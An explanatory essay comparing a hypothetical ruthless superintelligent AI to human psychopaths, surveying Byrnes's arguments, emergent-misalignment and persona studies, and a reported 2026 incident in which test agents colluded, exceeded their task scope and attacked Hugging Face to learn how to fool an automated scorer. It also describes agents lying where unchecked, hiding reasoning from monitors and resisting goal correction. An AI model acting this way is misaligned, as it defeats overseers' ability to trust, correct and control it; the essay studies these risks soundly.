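Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Most of Byrnes's critics dispute the last two claims.

### Approval and sympathy

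Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If you are talking to Zoe, your brain scores it as good when she seems pleased and bad when she seems upset, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. Byrnes thinks most people get this signal thousands of times a day, including when they only imagine someone's reaction. Sympathy Reward, a related signal, makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. He attributes both to a small circuit in the hypothalamus, but the circuit is still a hypothesis.

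On this account, the brain's reward function responds to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. A man who considers robbing a friend feels bad about the plan itself, even if nobody could ever find out. AI researchers almost always write reward functions that score only outward behaviour and its results.

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people let their values change. If the people you admire would think well of you for changing your mind, you will probably want to be someone who can. An AI without this reward would have a reason to resist such changes. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would want to keep that goal until it succeeded, because otherwise it would stop working on a cure. Its developers might then find it hard to correct a mistaken goal.

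### "Don't get caught"

Byrnes defends the fourth claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He argues that an AI would never manage to run an innovative company for years by choosing actions at random. He sees only two realistic ways for it to find actions that would work. It could search for them, as a consequentialist agent does, or copy what skilled humans do.

Reinforcement learning and planning programs mostly work by search, and they will use any method that scores well. Byrnes cites a 2020 post by the AI company DeepMind about systems that exploit loopholes. In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

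Byrnes calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers", because they can turn a harmless instruction into a dangerous one. An agent that wants a person to be happy might drug him by force. If its developers penalise lying, it learns that *getting caught* lying is bad.

Suppose an agent writes financial reports. An honest report earns 10 points. A false one earns 12 if inspectors miss it and loses 88 if they catch it. If they catch a share *p* of false reports, lying earns 12 − 100*p* points on average, so honesty scores higher whenever they catch more than 2%. But if the agent can tell which reports nobody will check, it scores highest by lying in those and telling the truth in the rest. The developers can't correct this with a larger penalty, because they can't penalize lies they don't find.

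One commenter doubted that training would produce such an agent. If chances to cheat safely are rare and the penalties are high, following the rules may score better than constantly looking for exceptions. He thought he would lose his closest friends if he only pretended to care about them, because people are good at reading each other. Developers have even more ways to detect pretense, since they can record everything an AI does, rerun the same situation and try to look inside the system.

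Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss the plot of a television show and then its actors. He thinks lying tires most people because they feel bad about it, which a sociopath wouldn't. He expects that developers who looked inside the AI would find deceptive plans and not know what to do about them. Retraining it the same way would give the same result, and penalising the plans they could detect might teach it to hide its thoughts.

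Babiak's high scorers got poor ratings from their colleagues, which gives the commenter's argument some support. But those colleagues had months to notice lapses, and a more careful liar would have made fewer. The argument is strongest for an agent that can't tell when anyone is watching, so it gets weaker as AI systems get better at recognising tests.

### Language models and the sealed box

Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default. He does not expect this of language models like today's, because he thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating people, and he thinks imitation can't produce superintelligence.

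Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, mathematics and industry without outside help. He thinks today's kind of language model could not do the same, however long it had.

Byrnes argues that if the models kept every new idea that seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate, so they would have to test ideas against some objective. As they learned more from these tests, what they had learned from humans would matter less. If each year they added as much new training material as they started with, human writing would make up a tenth of the total after nine years and 1% after 99. Byrnes expects the restraint they learned from that writing to fade too, leaving an agent that ruthlessly pursues the objective.

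A commenter objected that a model unable to invent anything would be a poor imitation of a human. People invent things by pursuing goals, and their social instincts keep most of them from pursuing those goals ruthlessly. A model that could copy the whole process might also copy the restraint.

Byrnes answered that models learn what people know much better than they learn how people come to know it. A model could imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but that wouldn't teach it to make sense of a field nobody has invented yet. He thinks better note-taking wouldn't help much. If a long line of workers, each employed for only an hour, tried to invent linear algebra by passing notes, none would have time to understand the earlier notes well enough to add to them.

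This part of his argument is a prediction about technology. He is asking whether a system can invent whole fields that build on one another, without human input, so new discoveries in existing fields would not settle the question. In *Foom & Doom 2* he predicts a change in AI methods much bigger than the one that produced modern language models. If language models reach superintelligence after all, he thinks they will do it by becoming consequentialist, so he expects ruthlessness either way.

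### Could a good character survive further learning?

Some people who accept that language models would need to keep learning still reject his conclusion. Developers already use *character training*, which teaches a model to behave like a particular kind of person, such as someone honest and considerate. A commenter suggested continuing this training while the model learns new things. He thought the good character would more likely than not last, though he was less sure about superintelligence. He pointed out that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, and often notice when a smaller goal they have set themselves conflicts with what they care about.

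Byrnes replied that character training depends on patterns in human writing. When people write "I will be honest", what follows is usually honest. He argued that the same training would produce a liar if everyone on the internet had lied right after writing that. He sees less reason to expect the method to work the further a model moves from human writing. Developers could keep an unchanged copy of the original model as a judge, but he expects a strong learner to find ways to fool it. If they let the judge make only small corrections, the model might slowly drift too far for these to bring it back.

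Byrnes's example shows that character training relies on human writing, but not how quickly the training would stop working. A model could learn a lot of new chemistry without changing its concept of honesty. Byrnes's conclusion follows only if the new training also rewards dishonesty often enough to outweigh the character training, which depends on what developers choose to reward.

A model's character could also change through *continual learning*, in which the model keeps learning after its release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen: developers may lose control over the lessons a model draws from new experience, the model may revise its goals when it reasons about them, and values may spread between copies through a shared memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety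 Evaluations Break* warns that a model could simply forget its safety training, because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things. But forgetting would not necessarily produce a sociopath, and it could also damage the model's abilities.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* is more hopeful and proposes research that would make a model's character much harder to override, even for someone who retrains it directly. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can fairly easily pick out a helpful character in today's models, but doubts that this is a good safety plan for superintelligence. Nobody can test either expectation properly until models learn on their own for much longer.

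### Does reward make an agent single-minded?

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner disputes a different step, the claim in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, and that the system need not seek the reward itself. A girl whose parents give her sweets for practising the piano may come to love music, or may practise out of habit, without making sweets her goal.

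This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will chase its own score, but Byrnes's argument doesn't require that assumption. His robot wanted people to notice it following the rules, which is different from wanting reward, and it would still have misbehaved in private. Turner also says he is not discussing systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous, which are the ones that worry Byrnes most.

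A commenter made a related point about planning. An agent can only judge plans by its own idea of what is good, and training might attach that idea to concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. A thorough search could then find plans that the agent mistakenly rates as loyal. But the same weakness would lead the agent to choose bridge designs that only look strong, so the commenter thought developers might have to solve the problem before they could build a very capable agent.

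This may be too hopeful. When a weak bridge falls down, the agent learns that it was wrong. Nothing similar happens when an agent misunderstands loyalty, unless a person notices and can still correct it.

Commenters also asked how Byrnes knows that search and imitation are the only two sources of great ability. For example, people learn a lot from being surprised, which seems to be neither. Byrnes answered that surprises improve our beliefs about the world but don't determine what we should do. Another suggestion was to let a well-behaved model think for a long time and then train it on its best work, but he expects mistakes to accumulate over many rounds. He conceded that ordinary programming can achieve impressive things, though he doubts it could lead to superintelligence. He said that if another general approach looked promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard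 of it.

That is a weak reason for Byrnes to give, because he expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. He may well be right that it will involve search, but if its design is unknown, we should be less confident that it will lack any brakes.

### Could programmers copy the human reward system?

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person, because they can read and change everything inside it. They also cited the brain's reward system, which is fairly simple but shapes a child's brain from the inside and gives almost everyone some empathy for friends and family. They thought developers could shape an AI at least as effectively.

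In a reply the same year, Byrnes objected that being able to see billions of numbers inside an AI is different from understanding them. Part of the disagreement was about which kind of AI the two sides were discussing, and Byrnes asked whether everyone could agree in advance to set the essay's conclusion aside if powerful AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way from current language models.

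Byrnes agrees that the human example is encouraging. People are consequentialist enough to build a civilisation and most are not ruthless, so he thinks a safe design probably exists. He is not certain, because a child also grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, and the reward system might not work without these. Developers would also have to know what the brain rewards, and no one has worked that out in detail. If Byrnes is right about sociopaths, a mind can learn from the same society as everyone else and still turn out callous because its rewards are different.

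Even a faithful copy of Approval Reward might not be safe. One person who replied to Byrnes had deliberately replaced the ordinary person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose. He said that he had been pathologically selfless before, but now felt proud of doing selfish things, and that the deaths of people he loved had hardly affected him since. This is one anonymous account, but fanatics provide similar evidence, since many of them do terrible things to win their comrades' approval. An AI that could rewrite parts of itself could much more easily change whose approval counted. Byrnes says he has strong concerns about this too.

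### Amoral yet rational

Elina Nerantzi reaches a similar picture of AI by starting with Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath who wrote from prison that he knew many emotions only through words, reading and imagination. Similarly, a customer-service chatbot can recognise that someone is angry and reply soothingly, although it has never been angry. Nerantzi calls both psychopaths and AI agents "amoral yet rational", and compares them to *homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who thinks only of his own gain. If such an agent's goal were to win at chess, it would treat blackmailing its opponent as an acceptable way to win.

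Nerantzi's main interest is criminal responsibility. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and can choose not to do it. Most scholars deny that an AI could be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. She points out that if lacking moral emotions is a good reason to excuse an AI, it should also count in a psychopath's favour. Treating the two differently requires another reason, such as that an AI can't suffer, which would also make it hard to punish.

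Nerantzi and Byrnes disagree, at least implicitly, about what an AI would need to have a conscience. Nerantzi thinks it would first have to be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. Byrnes describes Approval Reward as a signal that changes a system's goals, and an AI might have such a signal without feeling anything. The signal matters more than sentience for predicting whether an AI will hurt people. We might not call a machine good if it felt no guilt, but it would still be safe if it reliably avoided harm.

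Nerantzi also cites Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot, called EVR in earlier papers, to show that people need emotions to make good decisions. After his operation, Elliot became emotionally flat and could hardly choose a date for an appointment. His case fits her analysis badly, because an AI without emotions probably won't be as helpless as he was. A program can compare options by giving each one a number. In this respect, the AI agents Nerantzi describes are more like the fictional *homo economicus* than like any real patient.

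### Where the likeness to psychopaths fails

Even an AI with no social rewards would differ from a psychopath in other ways, some of which would make it safer and others more dangerous.

Psychopaths mostly act out of self-interest. Nerantzi calls both kinds of agent calculators of their own interest, but an AI agent's goal may have nothing to do with itself. An AI that wants only to finish a short task has no use for money or fame, so it is safer than a psychopath with the same job. For an AI with a large, long-term goal, the difference probably makes it more dangerous. It would still need to protect itself and gather resources to reach that goal. A selfish man may retire once he is rich, and he won't give up his life for a plan. He also has trouble trusting other selfish people, whereas Byrnes notes that copies of an AI could cooperate closely if they all wanted the same outcome.

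*Boredom* is typical of psychopaths, and Hare's checklist has an item for it. One of Byrnes's readers imagined an intelligent sociopath as a thrill-seeker who treats people as the most interesting toys in the world. An AI that never got bored would have no reason to torment people for entertainment, which makes it safer. But it could spend ten years on a tedious plan that a psychopath would drop after a month, and this probably matters more for large-scale harm. Some researchers already reward learning systems for exploring what is new to them, so developers could give an AI something like boredom.

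An AI has no *bodily appetites* either, so it won't commit the crimes they drive, such as sexual assault or stealing to buy drugs. But a psychopath's body also limits him, because he has to sleep, he eventually gets full, and the police can lock him up. An AI can work all night and run on computers in several countries at once. It still needs electricity and hardware, and people have a way to stop it while they control these. If an AI ever controlled its own supply of both, having no body would make it more dangerous than any human criminal.

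Psychopaths can also have strong drives for dominance and cruelty, which an AI might lack. Byrnes calls the hypothetical source of sympathy a "compassion / spite circuit" because he thinks it can also make people enjoy an enemy's pain. An AI without that circuit would lack spite as well as compassion. It might kill people who were in its way, but it would not aim to make them suffer, which would make it safer than a sadist with the same power.

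*Poor impulse control* is the most worrying difference. It ruins many psychopaths' plans and helps the police catch them. Byrnes's theory suggests one reason for it. He thinks people who are saving up for a car keep going mostly because they feel proud along the way, and that this pride comes from Approval Reward. Someone with little Approval Reward would get less of this encouragement, which could explain why Cleckley's psychopaths were aimless as well as callous. A planning program doesn't need this pride, because it can choose each step by calculating where it leads. If Byrnes is right, removing Approval Reward may spoil a person's long-term plans but not an AI's.

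An impulsive AI would probably do something alarming early, while its developers could still change it. A patient AI could behave well for years if that served its goal, so its developers would get much less warning.

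## Do current AI models behave like any of these people?

The patient, ruthless AI that Byrnes expects does not exist yet. But researchers have deliberately made some existing models behave badly, and others have behaved badly without anyone intending it. The models deliberately made to behave badly mostly resemble fictional villains. The best-documented case of unintended bad behavior looks more like a team that would do almost anything to pass an exam.

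### Bad code and broad malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* several language models, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for computer code with an answer that had security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

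*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from that study. The effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational and so had an innocent purpose.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model eight of Betley's open-ended questions, and another AI scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers:

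| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning itself. But insecure code lowered scores far more in all four models.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect without bad code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

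To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a program that breaks it down into about two million *features* that each tend to respond to a certain kind of text. The feature that most strongly controlled the effect responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in an ordinary copy of GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, the bad behaviour decreased. Several other important features responded to sarcasm.

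Their explanation starts with the model's original training, in which it learns to imitate all sorts of people, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too. This would also explain Betley's educational control, because a teacher who writes insecure code for a lesson isn't a villain.

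In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents of the kind used to train language models for the origin of such features. They kept finding stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Runjin Chen, described something similar in 2025. Their *persona vectors* are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and some seem to trigger toxic or deceptive behaviour. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling such traits, includes a persona called "evil", defined as seeking to make humans suffer "out of malice and hatred". Its other personas include a "loser" who lacks confidence and gives up easily.

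### Why a villain is not a missing brake

The "sociopath" in AI debates lacks one motive for restraint, because it doesn't care whether people suffer. The villain has a separate motive, malice, and wants them to suffer. Losing all concern for others would not make someone start hating them.

The two also behave differently. An indifferent AI with the goal of staying in use would have good reason to answer the question about money sensibly, since that would please the user and attract no attention. Recommending a bank robbery brought the misaligned models no benefit and immediately revealed their misalignment.

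Wang and colleagues came close to directly testing whether a lack of restraint is enough to make a model malicious. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it had not learned to refuse harmful requests. At first it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of serious problems in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. It became broadly malicious only after they fine-tuned it on bad advice, and it was then about as malicious as the ordinary version after the same fine-tuning.

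Two things limit what this shows. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on a different model, the version without safety training became substantially worse than the ordinary one, so safety training did restrain that model. Also, if Byrnes is right, a model without safety training still gets some restraint from the people whose writing it imitates.

The model's malicious behavior was also easy to reverse, so it seems more like a role the model had taken on than the effect of a brain injury. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, almost none of the misaligned model's answers were malicious. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

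But the models also become less consistent when they change roles, whereas fictional villains usually have a plan and stick to it. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before further training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, although they did not do detectably worse on a test of general knowledge.

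### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

A model can also learn to cheat without becoming malicious. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test for malice. The toxic persona feature was somewhat more active than before, so cheating and malice may not be completely separate.

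A much more serious case of cheating came in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

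OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents tasks that were impossible to solve. They kept trying to get a passing score anyway, and most joined the attack because they hoped to learn how to fool the automatic scorer by finding out how it worked. The investigators had an AI sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 expressed an interest in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 expressed a wish to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting closely, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its behaviour.

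The agents were also trying to get around a check that the scorer did not make. Like the ISIS fighters who defended Dabiq because of a prophecy, they put enormous effort into a plan based on a false belief.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered this manipulative. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

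Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They reasoned far more often about fooling automated systems, including the scorer and the security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

### Callous, obsessed or neither?

The agents knew they shouldn't attack Hugging Face and mostly did it anyway, which resembles how Cima and colleagues described psychopaths. But the agents showed little sign of the selfishness that usually goes with psychopathy. Some risked failing their own tasks so the others could learn something useful. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls this "peer altruism" and describes agents pressing one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way".

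In this respect, the agents were more like zealots, who are loyal to their own side and give little weight to everyone else. They also treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to carry on, as zealots often do. But most zealots join a movement because they want to belong or to be respected, and we have no good evidence that these agents wanted either.

A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This fits the agents' interest in the scorer, but it fits the sacrifices less well, because an agent that ruins its own chances isn't trying to maximise its own score. Still, some agents may have thought they had little to lose. One wrote that its "utility" was perhaps "already near zero" before concluding that a sacrifice was rational.

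Obsession is probably the closest human comparison, because the agents kept going after they had concluded that their tasks were impossible. But an obsessive founder's work has to compete with her family, her friends and her need for sleep. The agents had one assignment and, as far as anyone can tell, no competing desires. They lacked this restraint more clearly than they lacked concern for outsiders, which was weak but not entirely absent.

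We should be careful about generalising from these agents to all AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that ended up communicating had usually been given impossible tasks, so, like prisoners, they were not a random sample. Most of the activity also came from one unreleased model, which the investigators call "highly persistent". But once agents were in contact with the group, they usually joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack took part. Since they were copies of a few models, this is much weaker evidence than 533 independent decisions would be.

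We also don't know how the agents came to behave like this. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that cheated together got higher rewards, their apparent loyalty may be a habit that training reinforced.

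### Single-minded or just a mess?

Some researchers doubt that AI failures will usually involve steadily pursuing a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an Anthropic research programme, examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving too erratically to pursue any goal.

They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

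Suppose two darts players both miss the bullseye by 10 centimetres on every throw. One always hits the same spot to the left, so her error is all bias, while the other misses equally in every direction, so his is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first player and 1 for the second. A ruthless AI with the wrong goal ought to resemble the first player.

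Researchers asked several models from 2025 questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, repeating each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question, so it isn't fully explained by harder questions taking longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

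Hägele and colleagues wrote in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog that as tasks get harder, incoherence increasingly dominates failures "rather than systematic misalignment". That pattern would make an advanced AI more like EVR, who was intelligent but couldn't stick to a sensible plan, than like a competent psychopath.

Critics replied that the definition of incoherence can't support that conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model hardly ever makes a mistake, but it counts as almost completely incoherent because its tiny errors are nearly all variance. By the same definition, a rock is perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the paper more or less assumes that AIs won't deliberately deceive people. In the discussion, someone who appears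 to be one of the researchers conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the question even if we accept the definition. Most of the tasks had a right answer that the developers also wanted, so the experiments measured how reliably models hit the intended target and could not show how reliably a model would pursue a target of its own. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they write that bias could come to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing.

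The Hugging Face attack seems to have involved both kinds of failure. Many of the agents had not clearly identified how the attack would help them and were just looking for something useful, but as a group they spent days pursuing the same kind of goal.

One of the paper's results may help explain this. Averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias. Suppose a single agent has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 90, so its incoherence is 90%. Averaging 10 such agents reduces the variance to 9 and the incoherence to 47%, and with 100 agents the incoherence falls to 8%. A group of agents can't average their actions this neatly, especially when an action can't be undone. But if they correct one another's random mistakes and share the same wrong goal, the group will pursue that goal more consistently than any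 of them would alone.

### Giving models a personality test

A test that could identify a psychopathic AI before it did harm would be useful. Several teams have given language models questionnaires about the *Dark Triad* of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people strategically).

Ordinary models don't score especially high on these questionnaires. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) had seven of them rate 27 statements from 1 to 5. The average scores were 2.16 for psychopathy, 2.65 for narcissism and 2.73 for Machiavellianism.

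The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other personality questionnaires, filled in the way the most extreme possible person would answer. The shortest set had only 36 statements. These are some of the results for models trained to be high in psychopathy, Machiavellianism or all three traits:

| Measure | Before | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 | 3.57 |
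| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 | 3.99 |
| Accepts harm that is hard to justify | 22% | 50% | 54% | 44% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.44 |

The models trained on psychopathy were less psychopathic than those trained on Machiavellianism, so the training seems to have produced a generally nasty character rather than a specific personality disorder. Training on insecure code had a similar effect.

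The third row of the table also suggests that the fine-tuned models are more like people playing a villain than people who have lost an inhibition. Its dilemmas describe harm that is wrong both by ordinary moral rules and by a calculation of the consequences. The models accepted that harm about half the time. Koenigs and colleagues' patients, who had lost much of their social emotion, unanimously rejected harm in the most clear-cut cases they were given, such as abandoning a baby for convenience, though their dilemmas weren't the same as the models'.

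Lulla and colleagues, who separately studied antisocial traits in 318 volunteers, say that the AI models closely mirrored antisocial humans. The comparison is weak in places. For example, their best statistical model of narcissism predicted the volunteers' scores less accurately than guessing the average would have. The lying test was also a set of written choices, which may be poor evidence of what an AI model would do during a long task with real tools.

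*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) tried changing dark-trait features inside a model directly, and reports that the model's tendency to exploit people can change separately from its tendency to deceive them. If so, a single "darkness" score could be as misleading as a total score on Hare's checklist, which can hide the difference between a callous person and an impulsive one.

A more basic problem is that a model's answers depend on the prompt. Costa and Vicente changed the answers by telling models whom to play. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) compares the Dark Triad scores of seven models told to make themselves look good or bad, as a job applicant or a defendant might. Psychologists worry that people fake questionnaires too, but a person who does so still has a personality of his own, and it isn't clear that a language model has one apart from the role it is playing.

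Self-descriptions can also be badly wrong when nobody has asked the model to fake anything. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of one model on six kinds of bad examples. They then described a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one, and asked each copy which it resembled. They also asked each copy 350 other questions ten times and counted how many got at least one harmful answer:

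| Training data | Says it resembles the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice described themselves accurately. The other three behaved very harmfully but identified with the well-behaved AI every time. When researchers showed the insecure-code copy one of its own very harmful answers next to a different answer, it picked its own as the more typical only 14% of the time, far less often than chance.

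A human who answered like this would probably be lying. But Weckauff and colleagues found early signs that the model represents harmful behaviour and its description of itself almost independently, so training can change one and leave the other mostly unchanged. If that is right, the copy is not hiding anything, and cleverer questions might not produce a more accurate answer.

Hare's assessors interview a person and read his criminal record. For an AI, the nearest equivalent to that record is a log of what it did on long tasks, including tasks it couldn't complete honestly. Even a log like this can miss rare behaviour. All of Weckauff's models looked less harmful when the researchers judged them on one answer per question instead of the worst of ten.

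## How widely do human motives vary, and why?

According to the spread inference, people differ so much from one another that they are a poor guide to any other kind of mind. To judge this inference, we need to know how large the differences are, and whether people at the extremes have different motives or the same motives as other people, but much stronger or weaker.

### How common is psychopathy?

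*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. It estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

Studies that used Hare's checklist or its short version gave an average prevalence of psychopathy of 1.2%, compared with 5.4% for other methods, mostly questionnaires. The checklist is stricter partly because it gives points for crimes, which law-abiding people don't get. Researchers who use a questionnaire have to choose their own cutoff. Three of the studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above average, which about 2.3% of people will do on any trait if scores follow a bell curve.

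The gap also depends on who took part. The students in all seven of the review's university samples filled in questionnaires. The average rate among students was 8.1%, compared with 1.9% in community samples and 12.9% in three samples of employees. When Sanz-García and colleagues took the type of sample into account, the difference between the checklist and other methods narrowly missed statistical significance. One of the few checklist studies left out men with antisocial personality disorder, who are more likely than most to be psychopaths, so 1.2% may be a little too low.

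Members of the same team (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) later applied six definitions of psychopathy to one group of 682 Spanish adults, which avoided comparing different kinds of people. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* reports consistently low rates. Byrnes's rough guess that 1% of people aren't internally motivated to follow social norms is close to the checklist figure, but the checklist doesn't measure why people follow norms.

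### A type or a matter of degree?

These percentages make psychopathy sound like something a person either has or doesn't have. Psychologists use *taxometric* methods to test whether a trait is all-or-nothing in this way.

Suppose a researcher sorts a crowd of men and women into bands by shoulder width, then checks within each band whether taller people have longer beards. Nearly everyone in the narrowest band is a woman and nearly everyone in the widest is a man, so she finds little correlation in either. The middle band contains both sexes, and the men in it tend to be taller and have longer beards, so height and beard length are correlated there. A peak in the correlation in the middle band suggests that the crowd contains two types of people, because she wouldn't expect one if people differed only by degree.

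In 2007 Jean-Pierre Guay and colleagues applied taxometric methods to the checklist scores of 4,865 male prisoners and found evidence for a continuum. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reached the same conclusion about callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, in teenagers. Taxometric methods can miss a very small group, but 19% of the prisoners in Guay's study scored 30 or more, so the methods should have had a good chance of detecting a separate type if those prisoners had formed one.

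A trait can vary continuously without following a bell curve. Most of the managers Babiak studied scored close to zero, with a few spread along a long tail. The cutoff for psychopathy within that tail is a convention. In a meta-analysis of people who had killed someone, 27.8% counted as psychopaths with a cutoff of 30 on the checklist, and 34.4% did with a cutoff of 25.

This weakens the removal inference. If psychopaths differ from other people by degree, many of them have a weak conscience rather than none, so their behaviour can't directly show what a mind with no conscience would do.

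### People who give a kidney to a stranger

At the other extreme, some people donate a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarian on their own initiative, cites an estimate of about 4,000 such donations in the United States between 2001 and 2022. These donors are far rarer than psychopaths, even under the strictest definition of psychopathy.

Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 kidney donors and 20 other people while they looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces. The donors' right amygdala responded more strongly to the fearful faces, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*. Discover's *Seat of selflessness found in brains of extreme altruists* reports that it was also 8% larger. Earlier studies had found the opposite in psychopaths, so *Neural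 and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014) suggests that people vary along a "caring continuum", with extraordinary altruists at one end. But the groups were small, and the scans can't show that a more responsive amygdala led anyone to donate.

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, studied 347 altruists, including organ and bone marrow donors, aid workers and people who had risked their lives to rescue someone. The altruists differed most consistently from 207 other people in honesty-humility, which includes a reluctance to gain at other people's expense.

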